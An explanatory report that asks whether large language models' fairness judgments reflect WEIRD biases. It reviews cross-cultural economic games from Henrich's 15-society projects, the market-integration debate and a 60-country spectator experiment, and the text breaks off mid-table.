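# Testing AI fairness judgments against cross-cultural evidence on fairness norms

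## What is being tested, and with which games?

A fairness norm is a group's shared expectation about how to divide something, which members enforce through approval or disapproval. Since the late 1990s, anthropologists and economists have studied these norms by running short games for real money with foragers, herders, farmers and national samples around the world. Players in different places have divided the money differently. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give advice on fair division. Researchers can give a model the same games and questions and compare its answers with the human ones.

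Suppose two people out walking find an envelope containing $100, with no way to trace its owner. One of them asks a chatbot how they should split the money, and it answers that each should take half. An equal split is one rule among several, though it may seem too obvious to count as an opinion. The larger share could instead go to the person who spotted the envelope, the poorer of the two, the elder, or the one with children to feed. Because the question named no country or relationship, the equal split is the model's default response, the one it gives without any cultural cue. Perhaps nearly everyone would give the same answer, since neither person worked for the money. Or perhaps it mainly reflects the views of the people whose writing and ratings went into the model, and many others would find it odd.

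### A thin slice of humanity

Psychologists had the same problem with their own data. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) argued that behavioural scientists had been making claims about humans in general from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. It cited a count of participants in studies published in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. About 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

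Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan found that people tend to differ across societies, and that WEIRD people were often at the extreme on many measures, including fairness and cooperation. A sample drawn only from them can therefore mislead about people in general. The researchers did expect humans to share a great deal psychologically, but they argued that testing American students alone couldn't show which traits are shared and which are local.

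The imbalance has eased a little since then. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) reviewed all the research on human subjects that six leading psychology journals published in 2024 and found that 59% of the samples were still American. Petrutiu (2026) found in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7% of the samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023.

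AI models acquire their lean differently, in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. English is the language of 49.5% of websites, and Spanish comes next with 6%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe other sources of skew in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and WEIRD people are over-represented in that minority. Developers then filter the text for quality, and filters that treat Wikipedia as the model of good writing tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. People with little or no internet access contribute almost nothing. They make up 37% of the world, by the figure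 that Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) cite in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*. Many foragers and herders are presumably among them, so outsiders wrote most of the text about them that a model learns from.

In the second stage, human raters compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. These raters are not all Westerners. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI found contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In a voluntary survey of these contractors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces, 52.6% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as white.

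But nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and about 96% of the instructions in the data were in English. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, which uses survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries, reports that more educated people are culturally closer to WEIRD countries. Graduates may therefore be poor stand-ins for less educated people in their own countries.

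Only around 1% of the InstructGPT prompts that those raters ranked for training asked for a moral judgment, so anything they taught the model about dividing money was mostly indirect. Outsiders know less about later models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation of six model families and found few details on how companies choose and train raters, or on how the raters' backgrounds might shape the data.

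A more varied pool of raters would not necessarily fix this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that the usual method combines all the ratings into a single score, which hides disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer "half each" for the envelope and 40% prefer a larger share for the finder, a model that learns to maximize the score may well answer "half each" every time rather than 60% of the time.

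There is evidence that the lean appears in models' output. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll on values and attitudes, a thousand times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model resembled the population less as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

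The answers to all of those questions may have reflected the use of English as much as the model's values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, therefore asked a model moral questions in each country's languages. Its answers were still closest to those of people in WEIRD countries. However, it judged tax cheating, fare dodging and bribes much more harshly than the public in most countries did, so "WEIRD" does not fully describe it, and on some matters a model may resemble no population at all. Both studies give good reason to test fairness, but they asked about values in general rather than the division of money, and they used models that are now well behind the frontier (GPT-4o-mini in the second).

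### The rules of the games

Experimenters usually pay players in cash and keep them anonymous to one another. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe the three games their field teams used and the usual results among students, who had been almost the only players before. They compare those results with a benchmark they call the selfishness axiom, under which each player tries to maximize his or her own money and expects everyone else to do the same.

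In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) provisionally receives a sum, say $100, and offers part of it to a second player (the responder), who knows the total. If the proposer offers $30 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $70 and the responder gets $30. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The game ends after the responder's decision. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing. A selfish proposer expects this and offers the smallest amount possible.

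Students don't behave this way. Their most common offer is almost always half, their average offer is between 40% and 45%, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes changes little. Some American responders have rejected small shares of $400, such as a fifth.

Because students often reject low offers, a generous offer does not show that the proposer is generous. A proposer who offers a student $20 out of $100 is rejected about half the time, and so keeps $40 on average. One who offers $50 can count on acceptance and keeps $50. Someone who cares only about money and knows how students respond will therefore also make a high offer. Generous offers do rule out the possibility that everyone is selfish and expects everyone else to be.

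In the dictator game, the first player decides how much of the $100 to give the second, who cannot refuse. A selfish dictator gives nothing, and this is the most common choice among students, although the average gift is usually between 20% and 30%. The most common transfer is half in the ultimatum game and zero in the dictator game, which suggests that fear of refusal raises ultimatum offers considerably.

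In the public goods game the conflict is between each player and the group. Give four players $20 each and let them put any part of it, privately and at the same time, into a common fund. The experimenter adds 50% to the fund and shares it out equally, whoever paid in. A player who contributes *c* dollars ends up with:

20 − *c* + (1.5 ÷ 4) × (everyone's contributions added together)

If all four players contribute their full $20, the fund grows from $80 to $120 and each leaves with $30. If one keeps the $20 while the other three contribute theirs, the fund grows from $60 to $90, each share is $22.50, and the free-rider leaves with $42.50. Each dollar contributed returns only 37.5 cents to the player who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Students who play once contribute between 40% and 60% on average, but most give either everything or nothing. When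 the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero. Some field teams reversed the game, so that the money starts in the fund and players take it out.

The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to a division like the one in the dictator game. Suppose the divider keeps $90 of the $100 and gives the recipient $10. An onlooker with $50 of her own can then pay $10 to have the experimenter take $30 from the divider. If she does, the divider ends up with $60, the recipient with $10 and the onlooker with $40. A selfish onlooker would never do this, because it leaves her poorer and the recipient no richer. A selfish divider who expects onlookers to be selfish would therefore keep all $100.

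In the spectator task, a spectator on a fixed fee decides how to divide the earnings of two strangers. The strangers do the same job, and a lottery pays one of them $6 and the other nothing. The spectator can leave the earnings alone, move $3 across so that both have the same, or choose something in between. The selfish benchmark predicts no particular choice, since the spectator's own pay never changes. The experimenter can also give the $6 to the faster worker instead of using a lottery, and see whether the spectator's decision changes. This shows which fairness view the spectator applies: always equalize, equalize only differences caused by luck, or leave earnings alone.

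### Player, judge and predictor

The games produce behaviour, but behaviour, judgment and norm can all differ in the same situation. Suppose a woman finds an envelope of cash, keeps $80 and gives her companion $20, then later admits that half would have been fair. The split is her behaviour, and what she says about it is her judgment. If her neighbours expect people to share what they find and think less of those who keep it, that expectation is a norm, but neither her behaviour nor her judgment shows whether it exists. The ultimatum and dictator games record behaviour, and the spectator task comes closest to recording judgment. Researchers dispute how well any of the games captures norms. Even once researchers have identified a norm, it doesn't settle what an AI should recommend, because a group can share a bad norm.

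A model can take three roles in a test. As a player, it is a party to the division and proposes, responds or contributes. (Nobody pays it, so "selfish" describes the pattern of its choices, not a motive.) As a judge, it rules on a division between other people, as a spectator does. As a predictor, it forecasts what a given population does.

The wording of the prompt does not always reveal the model's role. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, gave GPT-3.5 written profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and told it to play the dictator and ultimatum games as a member of each. The prompt made the model a player, but the researchers used it as a predictor, because they wanted to know whether its choices resembled those of real members of those societies. They also ran ChatGPT without a profile and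 labelled it the WEIRD benchmark. This assumes that ChatGPT's default responses are WEIRD, which a test of default responses has to check.

Success in one role does not guarantee success in another. In an invented example, finders in one town usually hand over about $25 of a $100 windfall, though most residents, asked as onlookers, say that half would be right. A model that always answers "half each" agrees with the residents as a judge, but as a predictor it is off by $25, and as a player it gives twice what the locals give. In a second town, finders also give about $25, but onlookers approve because the finder saw the money first. A better-informed model might predict the $25 exactly and still award half when asked to rule on the case. It would then fail as a judge, if failing means only that it disagrees with the residents.

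*Hidden Consensus* makes much the same distinction for Malaysia, where a model may know the relevant facts about the country yet evaluate everything by one dominant standard. Which role matters depends on who is asking. The two walkers with the envelope want a judge, while an aid agency about to hand out cash in the second town needs a predictor of how families will share it.

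## What did experiments in small-scale societies find?

Before 1996, nearly everyone who had played the ultimatum game was a university student, so nobody could have checked a forecast of how foragers or forest gardeners would divide money. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Tucson and the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta all offered 44% or 45% of the money on average. The main exception was Jerusalem, where students offered 36%. The results were so similar overall that some economists concluded that humans have an innate sense of fairness, or an innate taste for punishing unfairness, and built it into their models.

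### One village in the Amazon

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game in Camisea, a village of about 260 Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon. Machiguenga families hunt, fish and grow manioc. Each produces nearly everything it needs, and people rarely cooperate with anyone outside their kin. In the experiment, reported in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich 2000), each of 21 pairs of villagers divided 20 soles, a little over two days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired there. The average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%. Nearly half of the offers were below 20%, yet responders turned down only one of the 21 offers.

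Some players may have misunderstood the game, though Henrich tried to prevent this. He explained it in Spanish to the first 12 men as a group, and a schoolteacher explained it to them again in Machiguenga. Those 12 and everyone recruited later also heard it explained in private, and each had to answer at least two practice questions correctly before playing. Henrich excluded several people who still couldn't do so after half an hour.

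Henrich then repeated the procedure with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The students belonged to a community of about the same size, knew him personally, and played for $160, which was also a little over two days' pay. Their average offer was 48%. The size of the stake and the wording of the script therefore can't explain the low Machiguenga offers, and Henrich's manner probably can't either.

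Henrich also asked players about their choices. The Los Angeles students said they would refuse "unfair" offers, by which they usually meant anything under 25%. Several Machiguenga responders said they would take any money at all. They seemed to think they had been unlucky to draw the responder's role, rather than cheated. The few Machiguenga who offered half had all had more contact than usual with Westerners, especially American missionaries. They called an equal split fair but were sure their neighbours would have accepted less.

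Henrich concluded that an offer of 15% seemed fair to most Machiguenga. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about their behavior, because many responders found it hard to say why they accepted so little, and a person can accept a small share without thinking it fair.

### Fifteen societies

The result from a single village might have been a fluke. In 1997 a research network brought Henrich together with other fieldworkers and several economists, and they redesigned the laboratory games for remote places where many people couldn't read. Twelve researchers then took the games to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) first summarized the results, and the numbers below come from the 2005 account by Henrich and colleagues. In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game, each pair once and anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's local wage.

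| Society | Main livelihood | Average offer | Most common offer | Pairs | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 57% | 50% | 19 | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 40% | 51 | 0 of 51 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | Farming | 44% | 50% | 117 | 9 of 118 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 50% | 56 | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 30% | 30 | 8 of 30 |
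| Achuar, Ecuador | Gardening | 43% | 50% | 14 | 2 of 15 |
| Sangu, Tanzania | Farming and herding | 41% | 50% | 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 38% | 40% | 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening | 37% | 50%, then 30% | 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Kazakhs, Mongolia | Herding | 36% | 38% | 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Torguud, Mongolia | Herding | 35% | 25% | 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Mapuche, Chile | Farming | 34% | 50%, then 33% | 31 | 2 of 31 |
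| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 20%, then 50% | 55 | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 26% | 15%, then 25% | 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening | 25% | 25% | 15 | 0 of 14 |

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half, a much wider range than among students. Half was still the most common offer in seven of the 15 societies, so offering half is not just a Western habit. The averages also leave out variation within societies. Hadza offers, for example, averaged 33% but clustered at 20% and 50%.

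Rejections need careful reading too. Neither the Aché nor the Tsimane rejected anything, but the Aché had little to object to, since almost all their offers were close to half. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30% or less, and responders took them all. The Hadza rejected about a quarter of all offers, and nine of the 21 offers that were 20% or lower. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea did something that economists had not seen among students: many proposers offered more than half, and responders turned down offers above half about as often as offers below it. (In Lamalera the researcher showed responders invented offers, averaging 30%, so their rejections are not reactions to what their neighbours offered.)

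In about half of the societies, responders accepted nearly every offer, much as the selfish benchmark predicts. Proposers did not fit the benchmark in any society, because the smallest possible offer was never common. Fear of rejection may explain part of this, but people also gave money away when nobody could refuse it. In the dictator game, the Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, and hardly anyone gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students. Students are not representative even of their own countries in this game, since adults outside universities in industrialized societies usually give between 40% and 50%.

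Contributions in the public goods game also differed from those of students. The Machiguenga contributed 22% on average, against 43% for University of Michigan students who played under the same rules with the same experimenters. The Tsimane average of 54% was similar to a typical student result, but most Tsimane gave an intermediate amount, while students tend to give everything or nothing.

The fieldworkers varied in how they ran the games. One explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing out the fat of a hunted animal. Another invited the Achuar and Quichua to a *minga*, the local word for a communal work party. Some told players that the money belonged to the pair, and others that it belonged to the proposer. But researchers who kept to one procedure also found large gaps. Henrich got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche and 48% from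 UCLA students. John Patton worked in a part of Ecuador where the Achuar and Quichua live side by side and intermarry. He paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same risk of rejection. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. With only 14 or 15 proposers on each side, these averages are imprecise, as are those for the Kazakhs and Torguud, but an 18-point gap is hard to attribute to procedure.

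### Whales, gifts and village levies

Most of the fieldworkers knew the societies well, and they often recognized patterns from daily life in the way people played. When a whaling crew in Lamalera brings in a large catch, a designated person cuts it into fixed portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including villagers who did nothing to help. The stake in the game there was worth about ten days' wages, and dividing that much may have felt like dividing a large catch. Almost two thirds of the proposers offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more.

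In Au and Gnau villages, a person who accepts a gift, even one he didn't ask for, takes on a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward moment or in the form of political support, and the receiver ranks below him until the debt is repaid. People therefore often refuse very large gifts. A player who grew up with these customs might well make a generous offer to gain standing, or reject one to avoid debt, even though neither standing nor debt can result from an anonymous game.

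The Aché and the Hadza both hunt and share meat widely, yet they played very differently. Successful Aché hunters often leave the animal outside camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, and they give up their own share. Among the Hadza, sharing comes with complaints. Some hunters wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, and those who don't share face gossip and ostracism. PsyPost's more recent *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* supports this picture. The researcher it quotes says the Hadza give away much of the food they obtain, but he rejects the idea that they are unusually generous people uncorrupted by modern life. The Hadza's low offers and frequent rejections are roughly what one would expect from people who share because others insist on it.

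These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results. If the Hadza had offered half, their habit of sharing meat widely would have seemed to explain that just as well.

The Orma case is stronger because the pattern is more specific. When an Orma community wants a school or a road, it raises a *harambee*, a levy to which every household contributes and richer households are expected to give more. Orma players recognized the public goods game at once and named it "the harambee game". They contributed 58% on average, and richer players gave more, as in a real harambee. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of the levy, wealth made no difference.

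Even this evidence is weak, because only 24 people played, all of them men, and this was the only one of the project's 12 data sets in which wealth predicted behaviour. If wealth had no effect anywhere, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive almost half the time. But it would be a coincidence for the false positive to occur in the one game where local custom gave a reason to expect an effect.

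The game theorist Ken Binmore accepted the Orma reading but argued, in a commentary printed with the 2005 paper, that new players start from whatever norm the game brings to mind and then adapt as they gain experience. In one public goods experiment, about 90% of players were contributing nothing after repeated rounds with new partners. In his view, the field results show how people approach an unfamiliar situation, not how they would behave once they had learned its rewards.

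### Why some societies offer more

The team also looked for factors that could explain the differences across all the societies. They ranked each society on its *payoffs to cooperation*, meaning how far people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside their immediate family. Lamalera ranked highest because its people hunt whales in groups, and the Machiguenga and Tsimane were among the lowest. The team also ranked the societies on market integration, or how regularly people buy, sell and work for wages. Societies with more trade tended to have larger settlements and more layers of political authority, so the team averaged the rankings for all three into one index, *aggregate market integration*.

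To produce the rankings, the fieldworkers stood in a line, compared their societies with those of the people on either side, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. The best-fitting formula was:

average offer = 26.1% + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (aggregate market integration)

Lamalera scored 7 and 9 on the two indices, which gives a predicted offer of about 52%. The actual offer was 57%. The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, which gives a predicted offer of 34%, and the actual offer was 26%. Together the indices accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies, and they mattered about equally.

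That is a lot for two crude rankings, but they miss some large differences. The Achuar and Quichua had nearly the same scores, so the formula predicts about 31% for both, which is wrong by 12 points for the Achuar and by 6 in the other direction for the Quichua. The rankings also changed somewhat between papers. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) gave the Shona a 5 for payoffs to cooperation, and the 2005 paper gave them a 1. The team found that the results held after swapping any two societies next to each other in a ranking, but a move from 5 to 1 is a bigger change than that.

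The 47% also refers only to averages. The society a player belonged to accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was among people in the same society. The researchers could not explain this variation. After controlling for society, they found that a proposer's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict the offer. Wage work made no difference to ultimatum offers in six of the groups they checked, although Orma wage-earners offered more. Among the Tsimane, play varied by village, but players near the market town played no differently from those in remote villages.

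If trading directly made people fairer, those who traded most should have been fairer than their neighbours, but they were not. The team's explanation is that people learn from those around them what to expect and what to value. On this account, a wage-earner and a subsistence gardener in the same village grow up with the same norm, and markets change the whole village's norm over a long period. This fits the data, but so would some other difference between societies that is correlated with markets. The team said it could not tell which way the causation ran.

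### A second round

In the first project, nearly all offers in some societies, such as the Aché, were generous, so researchers could not see how responders would have treated a low one. In the second round, responders had to state in advance whether they would accept each offer from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%, and onlookers in the third-party punishment game had to state which offers they would punish. The researchers also standardized the procedure. The stake was one day's wage everywhere, translators checked each script by translating it back into English, and researchers did not use invented offers.

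*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported on punishment among 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including people in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. In every population, more people punished as offers fell from half towards nothing, but the amount of punishment varied widely. Overall, 56.5% of responders would have rejected an offer of 10%, with the share ranging from under 15% in five societies to over 60% in four.

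Onlookers varied at least as much. About two thirds were willing to give up a fifth of their money to punish someone who kept everything. Among the Gusii and Maragoli, two farming peoples of Kenya, more than 90% were willing, compared with about 28% of the Tsimane and Hadza. The Hadza had often rejected low offers made to them in the first project, so their reluctance here suggests that punishing someone for oneself and punishing someone for a stranger are separate habits.

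Rejecting generous offers also turned out to be more common than it had seemed. In six of the 14 non-student populations, rejections rose again as offers went above half, and in two of them roughly half of the responders would have refused the entire sum. The new results for the Au, Hadza and Tsimane largely matched the old ones, which is reassuring because these groups had given some of the most unusual results the first time.

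Punishment varied much more between societies than offers did. Differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer a responder would accept, and 38% of the variation in the equivalent measure for onlookers. Adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth raised both figures only to about 41%. Where a person lives is therefore a better predictor of whether they will punish a stingy division than any of these traits.

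Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. Where the smallest offer that onlookers left unpunished was higher by 10 percentage points of the stake, average gifts were higher by 1.7 to 3.1 points, depending on the statistical model. Henrich and colleagues took this as support for the theory that punishment sustains norms of sharing by stopping selfish people from coming out ahead. According to The Psychologist, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby cautioned that our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew everyone, so natural selection could not have prepared people for anonymous punishment. His objection concerns how the habit of punishing evolved and doesn't dispute the differences between living populations.

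### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used the second round to test the market finding again. Ten of the 15 populations were new to the project, and 2,148 people took part. This time the researchers replaced the line of fieldworkers with a measure of the share of calories each household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, averaged over the community. This average ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. They also recorded whether each player followed a world religion, in practice Christianity or Islam.

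The table shows estimated differences in offers, in percentage points of the stake, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The last column compares a fully self-sufficient community that has a local religion with one that buys all its food and follows a world religion.

| Game | 20 points more food bought | World religion | Both, from one extreme to the other |
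|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 3.4 | 6.4 (uncertain) | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 2.0 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 2.2 | 0.5 (no clear effect) | 11 |

The dictator result matters most because dictators face no threat of punishment. Across the 15 populations, the share of food bought accounted for 52% of the variation in average dictator offers, or 71% without the Au. The Au were again an exception because they bought almost no food and still made fairly high offers. So did the Sursurunga, a second New Guinea group that the team had added for this reason. Individual offers were again much harder to predict than averages. The full models, which included all the personal measures, explained only 10% to 14% of the variation.

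The religion finding is much weaker. Only about one player in ten did not follow a world religion, and these players lived in just a few places. The effect on offers disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between continents, and they called their conclusion tentative.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish unequal divisions. In the fitted model, the most common attitude in a community of 50 people was to leave any division unpunished, while in a community of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below half. The researchers had expected this because word gets around a small camp about a selfish person, and others can stop helping him. In a town, gossip doesn't reach everyone, so people who want to uphold a norm have to punish strangers.

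### Do markets make people fairer?

In 2010, the researchers suggested that markets and norms of fairness towards strangers had developed together, because trade works better when people can trust strangers they will never meet again. Several groups of critics replied, some arguing that evolved psychology played a larger role. In *Response—Evolution of Fairness* (2010), the team answered that it had never called evolved psychology unimportant, but had argued that genes alone could not explain the huge growth of cooperation over the last 10,000 years or how much societies differ.

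A more basic problem is that causation might run the other way, with fair-minded people prospering in trade and moving to market towns while others stay away. The review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* cites evidence against this from 57 communities in Ethiopia. Customary rights tie people there to their land, so they can't easily move towards or away from markets, yet the link between markets and cooperative behaviour still appears.

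Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, went further with a natural experiment, also in Ethiopia. The markets there grew up by accident around military camps, whose sites commanders had chosen for defense rather than trade. Rustagi compared people from the same clan who used the same market but lived at different distances from it. Those with more market exposure had stronger civic values and were more likely to have formed rules against opportunism.

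This is better causal evidence than anything in the 15-society projects, though Rustagi studied civic values and rules, not how people split a windfall. The effect may also depend on the goods being traded. People in the area mainly trade livestock, and a seller knows far more than a buyer about whether an animal is sick. Rustagi argues that traders needed their own rules and honesty because the state was too weak to be relied on to settle disputes. A market in standard goods with printed prices might not have the same effect.

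In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The stories of groups that had used money and traded between communities gave more prominence to helpful behaviour, trust, and moral rules that apply to everyone. Enke offers only tentative evidence that markets caused this, but the study shows that the association extends far beyond a few dozen field sites and does not depend on researchers' choice of game.

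The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace questioned whether culture was the right explanation. They ran a public goods game and a game with salt in villages of a single ethnic group in India, the Pahari Korwa, and found that behavior differed between villages. They argued that the original team had mostly sampled one community per society and so might have mistaken ordinary differences between villages, due to population and ecology, for differences between cultures.

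In *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied that they had sampled 58 communities in the first round and 34 in the second. In the second-round data, differences between societies accounted for 23.5% of the variation in ultimatum offers, and differences between communities within a society for another 3%. For dictator offers, the figures were 10.5% and 4.5%. The reply largely answers the objection, but the sampling was less even than the totals suggest. The Shona alone supplied 28 of the 58 first-round communities, though no society in the second round supplied more than four for the dictator and ultimatum games. The dictator figures also mean that about 85% of the variation in those offers was among people in the same community, so anyone forecasting how "the Tsimane" divide money has to forecast a wide spread of choices.

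*Markets, Religion, Community Size and the Evolution of Fairness?* (2025) objects that the market account assumes people in the distant past dealt mostly with relatives and had no formal norms of cooperation. Present-day hunter-gatherers, by contrast, live in camps with many unrelated people who come and go, and they have definite rules for sharing food according to need.

The 2010 claim concerned only dealings with strangers and anonymous partners, so it was narrower than this criticism implies. The researchers chose cash and anonymity partly because these bring market dealings to mind and keep players from falling back on the rules for kin or friends. But the criticism is a fair warning about how to use the data. A Hadza man who offers 20% of a pile of coins to someone he can't identify may do so because his people's rules for sharing meat have little to do with coins and strangers, not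 because they care little about fairness.

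## What do a 60-country experiment and studies of children add?

A player's offer in a bargaining game depends on what they think is fair, how much they want the money, and what they think the other player will accept. A spectator gains nothing and can't be refused, so their choice is a better guide to what they consider fair.

### Deciding with nothing to gain

*Attitudes to inequality*, a review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment with Norwegian 15-year-olds that shows how much the role can matter. As spectators, the teenagers saw that one worker had earned three times as much as another by producing more, and they could either leave the earnings alone or equalize them. They also divided 100 kroner with a partner after each had earned 50. Under any ordinary idea of fairness, each should then get 50, so giving less was a sign of selfishness. On average, the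 teenagers gave less than 50, but closer to 50 than to nothing.

Teenagers from the poorest and least educated families were as selfish as the rest, but as spectators they more often chose equal splits between other people. A researcher who had run only the task that measured selfishness would have missed that the two groups disagreed about fairness.

Another weakness of bargaining games, the same review points out, is that the money is usually unearned. People who disagree about whether hard work deserves more pay can still agree that two strangers should split a windfall equally. So the games that anthropologists took to small-scale societies show little about how people there would treat a more productive worker. In a spectator task, participants divide money that workers have earned. Undergraduates in Los Angeles who did an early version mostly paid two workers in proportion to what each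 had produced. But this was another sample of students, so the result may not hold for other populations.

### Six dollars or nothing

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) put the question to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which hold about 80% of the world's population. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their working paper, *Fairness Across the World*, in September 2026. The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators for its 2018 World Poll, with at least 1,000 people in every country and larger samples in China, India and Russia. Because the samples are national, the Tanzanian sample of about 1,000 people will include few Hadza, if any.

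Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) set out the design in draft slides. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and matched them in pairs. Each spectator saw one of three versions of the $6 division, picked at random:

| Version | Who gets the $6 | Leave it | Move some | Equalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
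| Merit | The more productive worker | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
| Cost | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0 | $3.60 and $1.20 | $2 and $2 |

In the cost version, the loser receives only half of whatever the spectator takes from the winner, so a spectator who wants equality has to destroy $2 of the $6.

Each spectator made a real decision about a different pair of workers, and according to the study's 2019 registration, the interviewers explained that the question was not hypothetical. All the workers came from the same pool and everyone knew where the $6 came from, so Norwegians and Chinese were judging the same sort of stranger in the same situation. An ordinary opinion poll can't hold the situation constant in this way. If a Norwegian and an American disagree about taxing the rich, they may have different ideas of fairness, or they may agree that hard work deserves a reward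 but disagree about whether the rich worked hard.

The researchers measured the result with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For two workers who end up with *x* and *y* dollars, it is the gap between them divided by the total:

Gini = |*x* − *y*| ÷ (*x* + *y*)

Leaving one worker with $6 and the other with nothing gives a Gini of 1, and an equal split gives 0. The middle option, $4.50 and $1.50, gives 0.5 because the $3 difference is half of the $6 total. The middle option in the cost version also gives 0.5, so a higher average Gini there means that spectators chose differently, not that the total was smaller.

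These numbers aren't directly comparable with the Gini coefficients of national incomes. The usual Gini formula can't go above 0.5 for two people, and the experimental average also depends on which options the researchers offered.

### Three fairness views

Suppose Ana packs 40 boxes and Ben packs 20. A lottery sets Ana's pay at 10 cents a box and Ben's at 40 cents, so Ana earns $4 and Ben earns $8. Someone who thinks all inequality is unfair would give them $6 each. Someone who wants to reward work but not luck would give Ana $8 and Ben $4, since she packed two thirds of the boxes. Someone who accepts whatever a fair procedure produces would let them both keep what they earned.

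In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues write these three views as formulas. If *X* is the total, *a* is what each person produced and *p* is the rate that luck assigned, Ana's fair share is:

- egalitarian: *X* ÷ 2
- meritocratic: *X* × *a*(Ana) ÷ [*a*(Ana) + *a*(Ben)]
- libertarian: *X* × *a*(Ana)*p*(Ana) ÷ [*a*(Ana)*p*(Ana) + *a*(Ben)*p*(Ben)]

The 60-country experiment defines a meritocrat more loosely, as someone who would divide equally after a lottery but would give the more productive worker more than the other. The formula would not work here because it could entitle a slightly more productive worker to slightly more than half, and the experiment did not offer that option.

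No spectator saw both the luck and the merit versions, so the researchers can't say which view any one person holds. They can estimate how common each view is, because chance alone decided who saw which version and the groups should therefore be alike. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), who use the same method in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, spell out the rules. Here is how they work in an invented town, with 100 spectators in each version:

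| Choice | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 25 | 50 |
| Move some | 20 | 30 |
| Equalize | 55 | 20 |

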